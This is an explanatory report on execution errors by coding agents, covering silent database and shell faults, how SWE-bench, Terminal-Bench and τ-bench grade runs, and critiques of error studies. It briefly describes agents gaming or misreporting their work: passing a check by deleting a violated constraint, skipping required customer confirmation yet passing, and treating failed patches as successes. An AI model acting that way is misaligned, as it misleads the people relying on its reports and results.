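# Execution errors in coding agents: database and operating-system faults that evaluation misses

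## What execution errors are and how coding agents are graded

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop, reading files, running commands, editing code, and using the output to choose its next step. An execution error is a fault that occurs when code or a command runs, whether or not it produces an error message. Agents encounter these faults often because most of their work involves running code and commands. Faults in databases, and in the files and processes that an operating system manages, can remain after the run that caused them ends.

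Suppose a small online shop asks an agent to repair its order page, which crashes whenever an order has no discount code. The agent opens the page's source file. To reproduce the crash, it adds such an order to the shop's development database under customer number 99. It loads the page, which crashes, then edits two lines and loads the page again. This time the page works, and the agent reports that the bug is gone.

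The agent's trajectory is the step-by-step record of its reasoning, its commands and their output. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as one turn, with one piece of reasoning and one action. It uses "error" only for a problem at some step and "failure" only for a bad final outcome. The shop's run does not end in failure, but it may contain an error, depending on customer 99.

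### Errors in a database

The shop keeps its customers in one table and its orders in another:

```sql
CREATE TABLE customers (id INTEGER PRIMARY KEY, name TEXT);
CREATE TABLE orders (
  id INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  customer_id INTEGER REFERENCES customers(id),
  total REAL
);
```

The word `REFERENCES` declares a foreign key: the customer number on every order must exist in the customers table. A foreign key is one kind of integrity constraint, a rule that stored data must satisfy. Other constraints forbid two rows with the same identifier, or an empty value in a required column. Say the shop has only customers 1 and 2, and the agent's script runs this:

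```sql
INSERT INTO orders (id, customer_id, total) VALUES (10, 99, 25.00);
```

If the database enforces the foreign key, it rejects the row, leaving the data intact, and Python raises an IntegrityError with the text "FOREIGN KEY constraint failed". An exception like this signals that an operation failed. It interrupts the code and passes up through the calling functions until one of them handles it. If none does, the program stops and prints the exception's name. The agent can then see that name in its output and use customer 1 instead.

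Without enforcement, the same statement succeeds. This happens by default in SQLite, a small database engine common in development work, where the program must turn on the foreign key check for each connection. The orders table now holds an orphan row, an order with no matching customer, and the agent's output shows nothing unusual. Later, a report that sums the orders table will include the 25.00, while a report that matches each order to its customer will leave it out, so the two totals will disagree. If the shop gives number 99 to a new customer, the order will be attached to that person.

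The agent made the same mistake both times. A safeguard caught the loud error, raising an exception and leaving the data intact, while the silent error damaged the data without producing a message. Some of the exceptions in an agent's logs therefore show that a safeguard worked, and counting exceptions misses silent errors entirely.

An exception can still leave wrong data in the database. Suppose the script lowers an item's stock from 5 to 4 and then tries to insert the order, which the database rejects. If the code put both writes in a transaction, a group of writes that the database saves all together or not at all, undoing the transaction brings the stock back to 5. In autocommit mode, the database saves each statement at once, so the stock stays at 4 for an order that does not exist. Django, a widely used Python web framework, uses autocommit mode by default. Code can also make an error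 silent by catching the exception and doing nothing with it.

### Errors in the operating system

A program must ask the operating system to act on files and directories, through system calls such as `open`, `write` and `chdir` (change the working directory). If a call fails, the operating system returns a numeric error code for the reason. On Linux, 2 means that no such file or directory exists, 13 that the program lacks permission, and 28 that the disk is full. Python turns the error code into an `OSError` or a more specific variant, such as `FileNotFoundError`, and the program stops unless it handles the exception.

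The shell, the program that runs typed commands, is more permissive. It records an exit status for each command, zero for success and another number for failure, and by default it then carries on with the next line. Take an agent that wants to empty a folder called `build-cache` and runs this:

```sh
cd build_cache 2>/dev/null
rm -rf *
```

The command has an underscore where the folder's name has a hyphen, so the `chdir` call fails with code 2. The end of the first line discards error messages, as scripts often do. The shell then runs the second line, which deletes everything except hidden files in the directory where the agent already was, the project directory. The deletion succeeds, and its exit status of zero becomes the status of the whole script, so the agent gets back empty output and a success code. If the agent had joined the two commands with `&&`, the shell would have skipped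 the deletion. In Python, the same two steps would have stopped at the first with a `FileNotFoundError`.

Zhao and colleagues describe a less destructive real run with the same structure. OpenAI's GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder whose history the program git records. At step 2 the agent ran a compound command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent proceeded as if it had worked, writing every page into the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when git reported that the folder was not a repository. The search in step 2 had probably found nothing, in which case the command falls back to the current folder. Moving into the folder one is already in counts as a success, so the operating system would have had no error to report earlier.

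### Grading by patch

Benchmarks mostly use outcome-only grading, which scores a run by its final result and ignores the steps. They differ in what they count as the result and in what damage a grader could detect.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a real change that resolved a reported issue and also altered the project's tests. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the change. It does not see the tests, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains. EvalScope's *SWE-bench* documents an agentic set-up in which the agent works through a command line inside a container, an isolated system with its own files. At the end, the software collects only the git diff, a list of changed lines that serves as the patch. A submission in SWE-bench's format consists of the task's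 identifier, the model's name and the text of the patch.

The testing phase then starts from scratch:

1. The grader removes all file changes and restores the project's original version.
2. It activates the environment prepared for that version and installs the project.
3. It applies the hidden tests, then the submitted patch. If the patch does not fit, the grader tries once to repair its format.
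4. It runs the tests and reads off a pass or a fail for each.

Some of these tests failed before the original developers' fix and must now pass. Others, which check existing behaviour, passed before the fix and must still pass; the median task has 51 of them. A test missing from the output counts as failed, and one failed test makes the whole attempt unresolved. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that this rule puts partial fixes in the same category as missing patches.

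If the shop's run were a SWE-bench task, the grader would receive only the two edited lines. The orphan row is in a database file that git does not track, and it would disappear with the agent's container. Installed packages, running processes and any deletion outside the repository would disappear too. Because the grader runs the patch in a clean environment, the patch may fail if the agent had to install a missing package to get its code to run. Faults inside the patch do reach the grader, but they affect the score only if a test triggers them, and the tests are often weak.

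Much of the evidence on database exceptions comes from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional software engineers checked. Django alone supplies 850 of the 2,294 tasks in the full benchmark, which helps explain why database exceptions appear in the logs of agents working on tasks other than database management. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the subset because, according to its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, they increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. This undermines the scores as a measure of ability, but it matters less for a study of which exceptions occurred in a given set of runs.

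### Grading by the state of a container

Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, such as compiling a program, configuring a server or training a model. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of a task: an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution. According to *Tasks*, Terminal-Bench's guide for task writers, the software copies the tests into the agent's container only after the agent has finished, and the tests check the container's final state. Every test must pass. Zhao and colleagues call the scoring "strictly outcome-only" because intermediate actions earn no credit.

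According to the *Overview* of Harbor, the framework that now runs such tasks, the agent works in an environment and the grading script then runs in the same one. The script writes the score to a file, and Harbor saves the trajectory in a separate record.

Under this scheme, the shop's orphan row would still be there when the tests began. A test that searched for orders without a customer would find it, but one that only loaded the order page would pass. Container grading therefore preserves the damage, but someone has to think of a test that detects it. Large-scale damage may show up without such a test, because an agent that deletes a program the tests need will fail them.

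Tests can also reject correct work. In May, Terminal-Bench (2026) released a revision that fixed one such task. Its instructions specified a PostgreSQL query, but its tests were written for the dialect of another database system.

Since the same month, task authors can run the grading script in a second container that receives only the files they name. Harbor (2026) presents this as a security boundary between agent and grader, and notes that the script no longer has access to the full state of the first container, such as its running processes. For side effects, such a task is closer to SWE-bench, because the script does not receive a damaged database unless the task author named its files.

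### Grading by the state of a database

The third method comes from customer service. Agents in τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench write no code. They talk to a customer, whom a second language model plays, and change orders or bookings through a fixed set of functions. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote each task so that only one final database can be right. The score is a product:

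r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but if only one is possible, will accept whichever saves more money. The agent may look up any data, but it passes only if its single write returns the bottle with the refund going to the right credit card, and its messages include the amounts 54.04 and 41.64.

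The functions in τ-bench also enforce some constraints but not others. If the agent enters a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the function returns an error. But the airline's baggage allowances exist only in the written policy, so the booking function accepts a wrong number of paid bags without returning an error. The agent still fails the task, because the final database differs from the expected one. An orphan row would also make the agent fail. Of the three methods, comparing whole databases is the strictest about unwanted writes.

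Not all of τ²-bench is that strict. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) list five kinds of check, and each task can use a selection of them: the database comparison, conditions on the final state, conditions on the conversation in plain language, information the agent had to pass on, and a match with the expected actions. Their new telecom tasks use only conditions on the final state, such as whether the customer's phone service works. The grading would not catch an extra change to a record that no condition mentions.

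An agent can also leave the database correct without following the correct process. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could return an item without the customer's explicit confirmation, against the policy, and still pass. Checking the final state also does not measure efficiency or the quality of the interaction, according to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026).

The grader also writes to a database, and it can make silent errors. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced one in τ-bench. The grader takes a fingerprint of the agent's database, resets the database, carries out the reference actions to build the expected result, and compares the two outcomes. It never restores the agent's data. This doesn't affect the score it returns then, but Chen's own set-up scored each run again after the session, when the database already held the reference solution. In that later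 scoring, 4,194 of 4,320 runs passed the database check, compared with 2,883 when Chen replayed the recorded actions on clean data. τ²-bench avoids this fault by replaying both the agent's actions and the reference actions in new environments.

### Three meanings of "survives evaluation"

Saying that an error survives evaluation can mean that an exception from the solving phase, when the agent works on the task, recurs in the testing phase. *Beyond Final Code* (Chen, Ma and Jiang, 2026) looked for such repeats in 3,977 trajectories and 3,931 test logs from eight agents on SWE-bench Verified. This is the most direct evidence of the three, and it shows a small effect. The paper's table of repeats adds up to 51 pairs. Five are IntegrityErrors, all from one agent on one task, and none is an OSError, although both exceptions occur in the trajectories. The grading method partly explains this, because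 the grader starts from a fresh copy of the container, where errors caused by the agent's own container cannot recur. The study collected printed error names, so it missed silent errors.

The phrase can also mean that a run with a faulty process passes. This is common. In the Terminal-Bench runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, 71% of the 610 successful runs recovered from at least one error. However, the figure does not separate runs with harmless errors, such as a mistyped command that the agent corrects after reading the error message, from runs that pass but leave damage behind. It also depends on annotators' judgement of what counts as an error, which is less reliable than a match between two logs.

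The most worrying sense of the phrase is that code passes its tests and does damage later, in use. The shop's patch might lower the stock and record the order without a transaction, and the tests would pass as long as nothing interrupted the program between the two writes. The evidence for this kind of damage is scattered across experiments that crash programs on purpose, audits of weak tests and reports of single incidents. It can show that the damage happens and how, but not how often passing patches cause it, and none of these benchmarks tracks what a patch does after its tests.

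## Exceptions in the logs of eight agents on SWE-bench Verified

An unhandled exception leaves its name in an agent's output, so a program can search thousands of trajectories for exceptions. In *Beyond Final Code*, Chen and colleagues searched the output of eight agents on SWE-bench Verified this way. They found that missing modules and type errors were the most common exceptions, and they concluded that `OSError` and database errors such as `IntegrityError` were among the hardest for agents to get past. Thousands of exceptions support the finding about the most common ones, but the conclusion about the hardest ones is based on a few dozen errors that could also be explained in other ways.

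*Unveiling Pitfalls* (Chen, Ma and Jiang, 2025) first appeared in March 2025, and its final version appeared at a software engineering conference in April 2026. The agents in the study all date from January 2025 or earlier.

### The agents and their logs

The researchers started with the top 30 submissions on the benchmark's leaderboard on 20 January 2025 and kept only the best version of each agent, which left 24. They then excluded agents whose trajectories omitted command output, did not mark where it began and ended, or had altered it. For example, they excluded Learn-by-Interact because its files contain neither the commands nor their output.

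Eight agents remained. W&B Programmer, which ran on OpenAI's o1, ranked first on the leaderboard with 64.6% of tasks resolved. CodeShell, which ran on an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, ranked 26th with 44.2%. CodeAct, Engine Labs and Tools all used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the eight agents are not independent samples of model behavior. By May 2025 a newer agent, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, had reached 66.6%. The study's error rates describe an early generation of agents, and current ones may well produce a different mix of errors.

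Each agent contributed one run per task, so the 3,977 trajectories are nearly all of the possible 4,000.

The trajectories come in several formats, so Chen and colleagues wrote a parser for each agent to extract its command output. They searched that output for any word ending in "Error:" and recorded the word and the message after it. If the shop's database rejects the order for customer 99, the search finds "IntegrityError: FOREIGN KEY constraint failed".

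The study's search for words ending in "Error:" misses most messages from the shell. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), a comparison of two of the eight agents, gives examples from CodeAct's trajectories. CodeAct's prompt named two different locations for the project, and the model looked in the wrong one. The shell printed "ls: cannot access '/repo': No such file or directory", which doesn't match the search. Python would have reported the same failure as a `FileNotFoundError`. The study's counts of operating-system errors therefore leave out most failures of the shell commands that agents use for much of their work on files.

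The pattern also misses Python exceptions whose names end differently. Django has several, including `ImproperlyConfigured`, raised for faulty settings, and `AppRegistryNotReady`, raised when code uses the database models before the framework has loaded them. A short script written to reproduce a Django bug can easily raise either. The pattern misses silent errors too, because they leave no text to match.

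The search can also produce false matches. For example, the line `except ValueError:` in a source file contains a word that fits the pattern, even if no exception has occurred. Chen and colleagues searched only execution output and checked the extraction by hand, which should have removed most false matches. They give no error rate for the extraction and acknowledge that inconsistent formatting may have led them to miss or misidentify some errors.

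### Exceptions and resolution rates

About half of the runs (1,985 of 3,977) contained at least one exception. Agents resolved 54.61% of the tasks in those runs and 54.42% in the others.

| Agent | Runs with an exception | Resolved, with exception | Resolved, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| W&B Programmer | 107 of 500 | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| Blackbox AI | 309 of 480 | 61.5% | 72.5% |
| Devlo | 336 of 500 | 56.8% | 61.0% |
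| CodeAct | 294 of 500 | 52.7% | 53.4% |
| Engine Labs | 300 of 499 | 54.3% | 48.2% |
| MarsCode | 215 of 500 | 55.8% | 45.6% |
| Tools | 268 of 498 | 49.6% | 48.7% |
| CodeShell | 156 of 500 | 41.0% | 45.6% |
| All | 1,985 of 3,977 | 54.61% | 54.42% |

With this many runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two overall rates is about 3 percentage points either way, so a large overall effect is unlikely. The mix of agents does not hide such an effect, because the weighted average of the differences within each of the eight agents is only about 0.3 points in favour of runs without exceptions. The difference varied by agent, with Blackbox AI doing 11 points worse in runs with an exception and MarsCode doing 10 points better.

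The number of exceptions matters more than their presence. Agents resolved 58.6% of tasks in runs with one or two exceptions, slightly more than in runs with none. The resolution rate was 54.9% with three to five exceptions and 52.1% with six to ten. It then fell to 37.2% with 11 to 15, 28.0% with 16 to 20, and 22.6% with more than 20.

Chen and colleagues also found that runs with more exceptions had more reasoning steps, with a Pearson correlation of 0.594 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation). Across agents, the correlation ranged from 0.374 for Engine Labs to 0.940 for MarsCode. The published p-values match samples of only the runs with at least one exception, so the correlation probably leaves out the other half of the runs, which had no exceptions.

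These results do not show that exceptions cause failure. Harder tasks are more likely to fail, and they also keep an agent working longer, which gives it more chances to raise an exception. Chen and colleagues say their correlation is neither predictive nor causal, but elsewhere they write that too many errors "significantly harms" an agent's ability to produce correct patches. Establishing that would require comparing runs of equal difficulty, or deliberately adding and removing exceptions.

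### Thirty-two types of exception

The search found 92 types of exception, not counting generic ones. The researchers kept the 32 that occurred in at least five tasks and with at least four agents. They then sorted these into one branch for exceptions built into Python and another for exceptions defined by a project or one of its libraries. Their counts add up to the following totals.

| Branch | Group | Main types, with number of occurrences | Total |
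|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | Dependencies | ModuleNotFoundError 1,053; ImportError 462 | 1,515 |
| Built-in | Parsing and compilation | UnicodeDecodeError 166; SyntaxError 163 | 405 |
| Built-in | Types and access | TypeError 992; AttributeError 841; ValueError 436 | 2,896 |
| Built-in | Operating system | FileNotFoundError 88; OSError 32 | 149 |
| Built-in | Control flow | RecursionError 29 | 29 |
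| Custom | Database | OperationalError 528 (Django) and 503 (SQLite); IntegrityError 168 (Django) and 119 (SQLite) | 1,382 |
| Custom | Framework models and validation | FieldError 107; ValidationError 79 | 186 |
| Custom | Framework commands and checks | SystemCheckError 30; CommandError 29 | 59 |
| Custom | Documentation tools | ExtensionError 6 | 6 |

`ModuleNotFoundError` occurred in 267 of the 500 tasks and `TypeError` in 217. The errors that the study singles out as hardest were rare, with Django's `IntegrityError` occurring in 14 tasks and `OSError` in 6. `OSError` makes up about half a percent of the 6,627 occurrences.

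Database exceptions look much more common, at 21% of the total, but some of them probably appear twice. When SQLite rejects a write, Python's SQLite module raises an exception. Django catches it and raises a matching Django exception with the original attached as its cause. If nothing handles the second exception, Python prints both. In the Django forum thread *Getting an error when adding multiple values to a ManyToMany field*, the output from a single rejected commit contained `sqlite3.IntegrityError: FOREIGN KEY constraint failed` and, further down, `django.db.utils.IntegrityError: FOREIGN KEY constraint failed`.

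The study's pattern matches both lines, and its table has a separate row for each name. The two rows for `OperationalError`, which covers problems such as a missing table or a locked database, are nearly identical, with 528 occurrences in 99 tasks for Django and 503 in 94 for SQLite. Double counting would produce this similarity, although Chen and colleagues do not discuss it. If Django re-raised every database driver exception under its own name, removing the duplicates would shrink the group from 1,382 occurrences to 747, or about 12% of the corrected total.

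The `IntegrityError` counts match less closely, with 168 occurrences for Django and 119 for SQLite. One reason may be that Django also raises this exception itself. For example, after changing a SQLite table, Django can check the foreign keys in its own code and report an invalid one without a prior SQLite exception.

The classification sorts exceptions by name, and one name can cover several causes. An `OperationalError` about a missing table can mean that the agent wrote a bad query or that a throwaway script never created the tables. A `ModuleNotFoundError` may come from a wrong import or from an environment without the package. The counts alone therefore do not support Chen and colleagues' interpretation of the database exceptions as a sign that agents lack knowledge of database programming and schema design.

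### How the study measures difficulty

Chen and colleagues treat an error as hard if it keeps coming back during the same run. They define a distinct error by three things: the agent, the task and the exact error line. Suppose the shop's agent sees "IntegrityError: FOREIGN KEY constraint failed" four times in one run and a `KeyError` once. That makes two distinct errors, one of which recurs. For each type of exception, they then calculate:

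recurrence ratio = distinct errors that appear more than once in their run ÷ all distinct errors

The agents produced seven distinct OSErrors, of which five recurred:

5 ÷ 7 = 71.43%

This is the highest ratio of any type. The ratio is 57.69% (15 of 26) for Django's `IntegrityError` and 50.00% (9 of 18) for SQLite's. `ModuleNotFoundError` was far more common but recurred in only 110 of 785 cases (14.01%). Fifteen of the 32 types never recurred.

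The average recurrence count measures how often a recurring error appeared:

average recurrence count = total appearances of the recurring errors ÷ number of recurring errors

Django `IntegrityError`s that recurred appeared an average of 10.47 times each. This average must include the first appearance, because the 26 distinct errors appeared 168 times in total, and excluding the 11 that appeared only once leaves 157 appearances for 15 errors. Each of the 15 therefore came back about nine and a half times on average. The average for `OSError` is 5.80, from 29 appearances of five errors. SQLite's `IntegrityError` has the highest average in the table, 12.22.

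The paper gives no confidence intervals for the ratios. If each distinct error were an independent observation, the 95% intervals would be:

- 29% to 96% for `OSError`
- 37% to 77% for Django's `IntegrityError`
- 12% to 17% for `ModuleNotFoundError`

On that assumption, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the rare errors and the missing modules. However, the five recurring OSErrors came from only three tasks, and Django's 15 recurring IntegrityErrors came from seven, so a few unusual tasks could have produced the whole pattern.

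### Why the same line comes back

The study interprets a repeated line as a sign that the agent failed to fix the error or learn from it. But one command can print the same line many times, as when a test suite reports an exception for every test that hits it. In one run, the same `TypeError` line appeared 106 times, and a few test runs with many failures explain this better than 106 repair attempts. The most persistent IntegrityErrors, with 29 appearances under each name, could have the same cause. Because the metric counts appearances across the whole run, it cannot distinguish 29 failed attempts from one attempt that broke 29 tests.

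The ratio also depends on how specific the error message is. SQLite's message for a foreign key violation doesn't include the table or the row, so two unrelated mistakes in one run count as one recurring error. A `FileNotFoundError` normally includes the path, so if an agent guesses three wrong paths, the study counts three distinct errors that never recur.

`FileNotFoundError` is a variant of `OSError`, but the study lists the two separately. `FileNotFoundError` never recurred, so its 88 occurrences must be 88 distinct errors. Together, the two types have five recurring errors out of 95, or about 5%, well below the 14% for missing modules. `OSError` therefore has the highest recurrence rate only if it is limited to the few errors that Python printed under that general name.

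Agents also raise exceptions on purpose. CodeAct and Tools had almost the same prompt, which *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes. The prompt told them to write a script that reproduces the reported error, run it to confirm the error, edit the source code, and run the script again. Anthropic, which built Tools, describes a typical run that follows this sequence. If the reported bug is a crash, an agent that follows these steps sees the exception at least once before it changes anything, and sees it again if its first repair doesn't work.

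For some tasks, that exception comes from the database. *Hierarchical Skill Evolution for Coding Agent* (2026) describes one such task, django-16950, in which a parent record has an automatically numbered primary key and a second unique identifier with a default value. When a form for adding child records refers to the second identifier, Django's form code wrongly clears that identifier. The database then receives an empty value for a required column and rejects the parent record. Any agent that reproduces the bug as reported will trigger that rejection, which normally reaches Python as an `IntegrityError`.

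Django's bug tracker has similar cases. In *Saving parent object after setting on child leads to data loss*, DeTar reported that an order could end up with an empty product number if the code assigned a product to it before giving the product an identifier. The database postponed the foreign key check until the end of the transaction, so a query inside the transaction could find the faulty order, but the commit failed. The fault was in Django, and the exception kept the faulty order out of the database.

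If agents deliberately reproduce bugs, that would explain several of the study's results. Runs with one or two exceptions may do slightly better than runs with none because the agent reproduced the bug in some of them. An `IntegrityError` may recur because the task is about that error and the bug is hard to fix, however much the agent knows about databases. This is an inference, since Chen and colleagues did not separate the exceptions in a bug report from those that agents introduced. Comparing each exception with the issue text would separate them, and someone could do that by hand for the 14 tasks with Django's `IntegrityError`.

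### How often these runs failed

In this study, most runs with a recurring `OSError` or `IntegrityError` failed their tests: four of five with `OSError`, seven of ten with Django's `IntegrityError`, and seven of nine with SQLite's. These figures suggest that such errors do not tend to slip past evaluation.

The table of failure rates almost certainly covers only runs in which the same line appeared at least twice, although the paper describes it as covering every combination of agent and task that triggered the error. The table has 104 runs with a `ModuleNotFoundError`, but the exception occurred in 267 different tasks, and so in at least 267 runs. Django's `IntegrityError` occurred in 14 tasks, but the table has only ten runs with it. In every row, the number of runs fits the number of recurring errors. The failure rate after a single `OSError` or `IntegrityError` is therefore unknown.

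The failure rate over all 3,977 runs was 45.5%. This is a low baseline for comparison, because recurring errors of any kind tend to come from longer and harder runs. The failure table totals 366 failures in 660 cases, or 55%, but it counts a run more than once if the run had several types of recurring error. The last two columns below give the probability of at least as many failures by chance if the true rate were 45.5% or 55%.

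| Recurring error | Failed | 95% interval | Chance at 45.5% | Chance at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSError | 4 of 5 (80%) | 28% to 99% | 14% | 26% |
| IntegrityError (SQLite) | 7 of 9 (78%) | 40% to 97% | 5% | 16% |
| IntegrityError (Django) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 35% to 93% | 11% | 28% |

All three intervals include both comparison rates, so the data suggest but don't establish that these runs fail more often. The two IntegrityError rows aren't separate evidence, because most of the nine SQLite runs are probably among the ten Django runs. The intervals also assume independent runs, but several of these agents worked on the same tasks.

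Repeating the experiment could change the figures considerably. CodeAct and Tools shared a model, an editing tool and most of a prompt, yet on 100 of the 500 tasks one succeeded and the other failed. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes Xingyao Wang, one of CodeAct's developers, as saying that even the same code run on the same problems typically gives different results each time. The failure rate for `OSError` is based on only five runs, so one different outcome would change it by 20 percentage points.

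Chen and colleagues present the failure rate as a rough measure of severity and call the association "indicative rather than causal", but they still infer that agents handle bugs inside a file better than faults in their environment. For `IntegrityError`, a simpler explanation is that agents trigger the exception deliberately to reproduce the bug they were asked to fix. If the bug itself raises the exception, an agent that never fixes it will keep seeing the exception and then fail the tests.

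### Exceptions that returned in testing

Ten of the 51 pairs of matching exceptions from the solving and testing phases were `TypeError` pairs, across four agents and nine tasks, and none were `OSError` pairs.

The five IntegrityErrors all come from a single run and are logged under Django's exception name, with no matching errors under SQLite's. Django may have found the violation with its own check, without a SQLite exception. The task may also have concerned an `IntegrityError` that the patch failed to fix. One run is not enough to tell how often integrity errors remain in the final patch.

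Nine pairs were ModuleNotFoundErrors, and they involved all eight agents but only two tasks. When every agent hits this error on the same task, both while working and in testing, the environment probably lacks the module, so the errors reveal little about the agents.

Of 1,832 unresolved attempts, 1,521 had a parsing or runtime error in the test log. Another 183 had only assertion errors, meaning the code ran but gave a wrong result. Even if each of the 51 pairs came from a different failed run, only about 3% of the 1,521 would have repeated an exception the agent had already seen. Most errors in testing were new to the agent, at least in their exact wording.

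Chen and colleagues conclude that agents misjudge their patches and stop too early. Anthropic reports a similar problem with the Tools agent, where the model cannot see the tests and often treats a failed attempt as a success. But the tests are partly responsible, since Anthropic also found patches that solved the problem but did not match the original project's unit tests. If a hidden test calls a function with an argument not mentioned in the issue, a working patch without that argument will raise a `TypeError`, and Chen and colleagues will count it among the patches with runtime errors.

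### Three bugs in SWE-bench

In 56 unresolved attempts, the search found no exception in the test log, so the researchers read these logs themselves. In 34 of them, the tests had not run, either because the environment had failed to start (18) or because the program had exited early (16). In ten others, every test had passed, but the benchmark still recorded a failure. Eleven logs contained errors in an unusual format, such as a message that the code did not raise an expected `ValueError`. The reason for the last failure was unclear from its log.

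Three tasks stood out because all eight agents had failed them for the same reason. All three come from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy:

- On astropy-7606, every patch passed all the tests, but the benchmark marked it as unresolved.
- On astropy-8707, the tests failed during setup.
- On astropy-8872, the test software failed while collecting the tests.

The SWE-bench maintainers confirmed all three bugs. By the time Chen and colleagues submitted the paper, the maintainers had fixed the first and were working on the other two.

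These bugs account for 24 of the 56 attempts but had little effect on scores. Correcting astropy-7606 adds one task out of 500, or 0.2 percentage points, to each agent's result. Correcting the other two could add at most another 0.4 points, and only for agents whose patches were correct.

The search was bound to miss other faults, because the researchers read only logs without a recognised exception and reported only tasks on which all eight agents had failed. For example, it would have missed a test that wrongly rejects a patch with a `TypeError`. The research group Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the share of faulty tasks at 5–10%, which would mean 25 to 50 tasks instead of the three reported. Anthropic also found grading problems when it inspected failed tasks, including faulty environments and patches that the installation process had applied twice.

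### The proposed remedies

Chen and colleagues recommend that agents check for errors before running code. A dependency check could find missing modules, the type checker MyPy could find some TypeErrors, and the code checkers Pylint and Flake8 could find syntax and indentation errors. SWE-agent already rejects edits that contain syntax errors, which raised its resolution rate by 3%. AutoCodeRover and Agentless run the reproduction script on the patched code, then run the project's existing tests.

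The researchers also propose giving agents established repair techniques, and they cite examples for type, dependency and syntax errors. They did not test any of these remedies in the study. The remedies suit the most common exceptions fairly well, but not the ones the researchers rank as hardest, because a type checker, for example, cannot check which customers are in a database or whether a disk is full.

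A change to the agent's tools may do more to prevent file errors. Anthropic noticed that models sometimes got relative paths wrong after moving out of the project's main directory, so its editing tool accepts only absolute paths. The same rule for shell commands would reduce the risk of working in the wrong folder, even when the mistake raises no exception.

Chen and colleagues' remaining proposals, which concern research, are a standard trajectory format, measurements of the energy that repeated debugging uses, and similar studies of other benchmarks once their agents' runs are published. A standard format would make exceptions easier to find, but someone would still have to read each run to find the step at which it went wrong, as Zhao and colleagues' annotators later did with terminal tasks.

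They also call for benchmarks that deliberately expose agents to problems such as missing dependencies and threats to database integrity. A database benchmark of this kind would have to check the stored data and constraints as well as the exceptions, because an agent can make an `IntegrityError` disappear by deleting the violated constraint.

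## Failed terminal runs: when an error starts and when it shows

A search for exception names finds the step at which a program reported an error. The agent may have gone wrong much earlier without any message, and finding that step requires reading the run. Zhao and colleagues did this for 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench and published the results in July 2026. Half of the runs had gone wrong by step 7, but the first visible sign typically came near step 16. Both numbers depend on judging in hindsight which error caused a run to fail, and later experiments give some reason to distrust such judgements.

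### The runs and their labels

The runs come from seven models. OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro are closed, while DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B have public weights. Each model worked inside three agent programs. MiniSWE is minimal, OpenHands is a larger platform with many tools, and Terminus 2 is Terminal-Bench's own reference agent. These 21 systems could have produced 5,040 runs on 240 tasks, but 1,197 runs ended abnormally or never finished. The researchers then kept the 89 tasks that all 21 systems had covered and lost another 75 runs to failed executions. This left 1,794 runs, 610 of which had passed, with more than 63,000 steps in total.

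Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the abnormal endings to infrastructure and concede that dropping those runs may bias the results. The bias could matter for operating-system faults, because a command that hangs or uses up memory can itself end a run abnormally.

*CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) had already published 71.4% of the later study's runs. It excluded successful runs of fewer than ten steps from its own analysis as too trivial to be informative. If the reused runs went through the same filter, the later study is missing quick, clean successes, and its successful runs look more error-prone than they should.

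Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run and cited its evidence. Two people then independently read each failed run in full, checked the evidence and set the final labels, settling disagreements by discussion. Their agreement on the cause of the failure, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect), was 0.83. Their agreement on the time points was at least 0.94, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Both people started from the same draft, which probably raised their agreement. Li and colleagues, whose annotators traced each failure backwards from the failing test, report a kappa of 0.73 for a similar label.

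### Three time points

The annotators marked up to three steps in each failed run:

- The **decisive error** (t_err) is the error that determined the failure. It need not be the first error in the run.
- **Lock-in** (t_lock) is the point after which the agent never correctly recovered.
- The **first visible sign** (t_obs) is the first step at which something in the run shows the error.

Two intervals follow from these:

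fix window = t_lock − t_err

observability lag = t_obs − t_lock

The lag can be negative, because an error message may appear while the agent still has time to recover.

GPT-5's website run shows how the labels work. The decisive error was the silent change of directory at step 2, which left the agent in the wrong folder. The annotators placed lock-in at step 6, where the agent set up a git branch and began to build the site, because it never reconsidered its location after that. The first visible sign was git's error message at step 23. The fix window was therefore 4 steps and the observability lag was 17. Running `pwd`, which prints the current folder, would have exposed the mistake at any time between the directory change and the error message.

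There may have been an earlier warning. The git commands the agent ran at step 6 normally fail outside a repository with the same message that appeared at step 23, but the published record shows no output for them. Perhaps the agent's command discarded error messages, or the published record is abridged.

Lock-in describes what the agent did and gives little information about whether the damage was reversible. The misplaced pages did not become permanent at step 6, and the agent could still have moved them at step 23. A mistaken `rm -rf *` is different, because the files are gone as soon as the command finishes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their unrecoverable errors are only "empirically unrecoverable", but the time points alone do not show whether a mistake was impossible to undo or the agent just didn't undo it.

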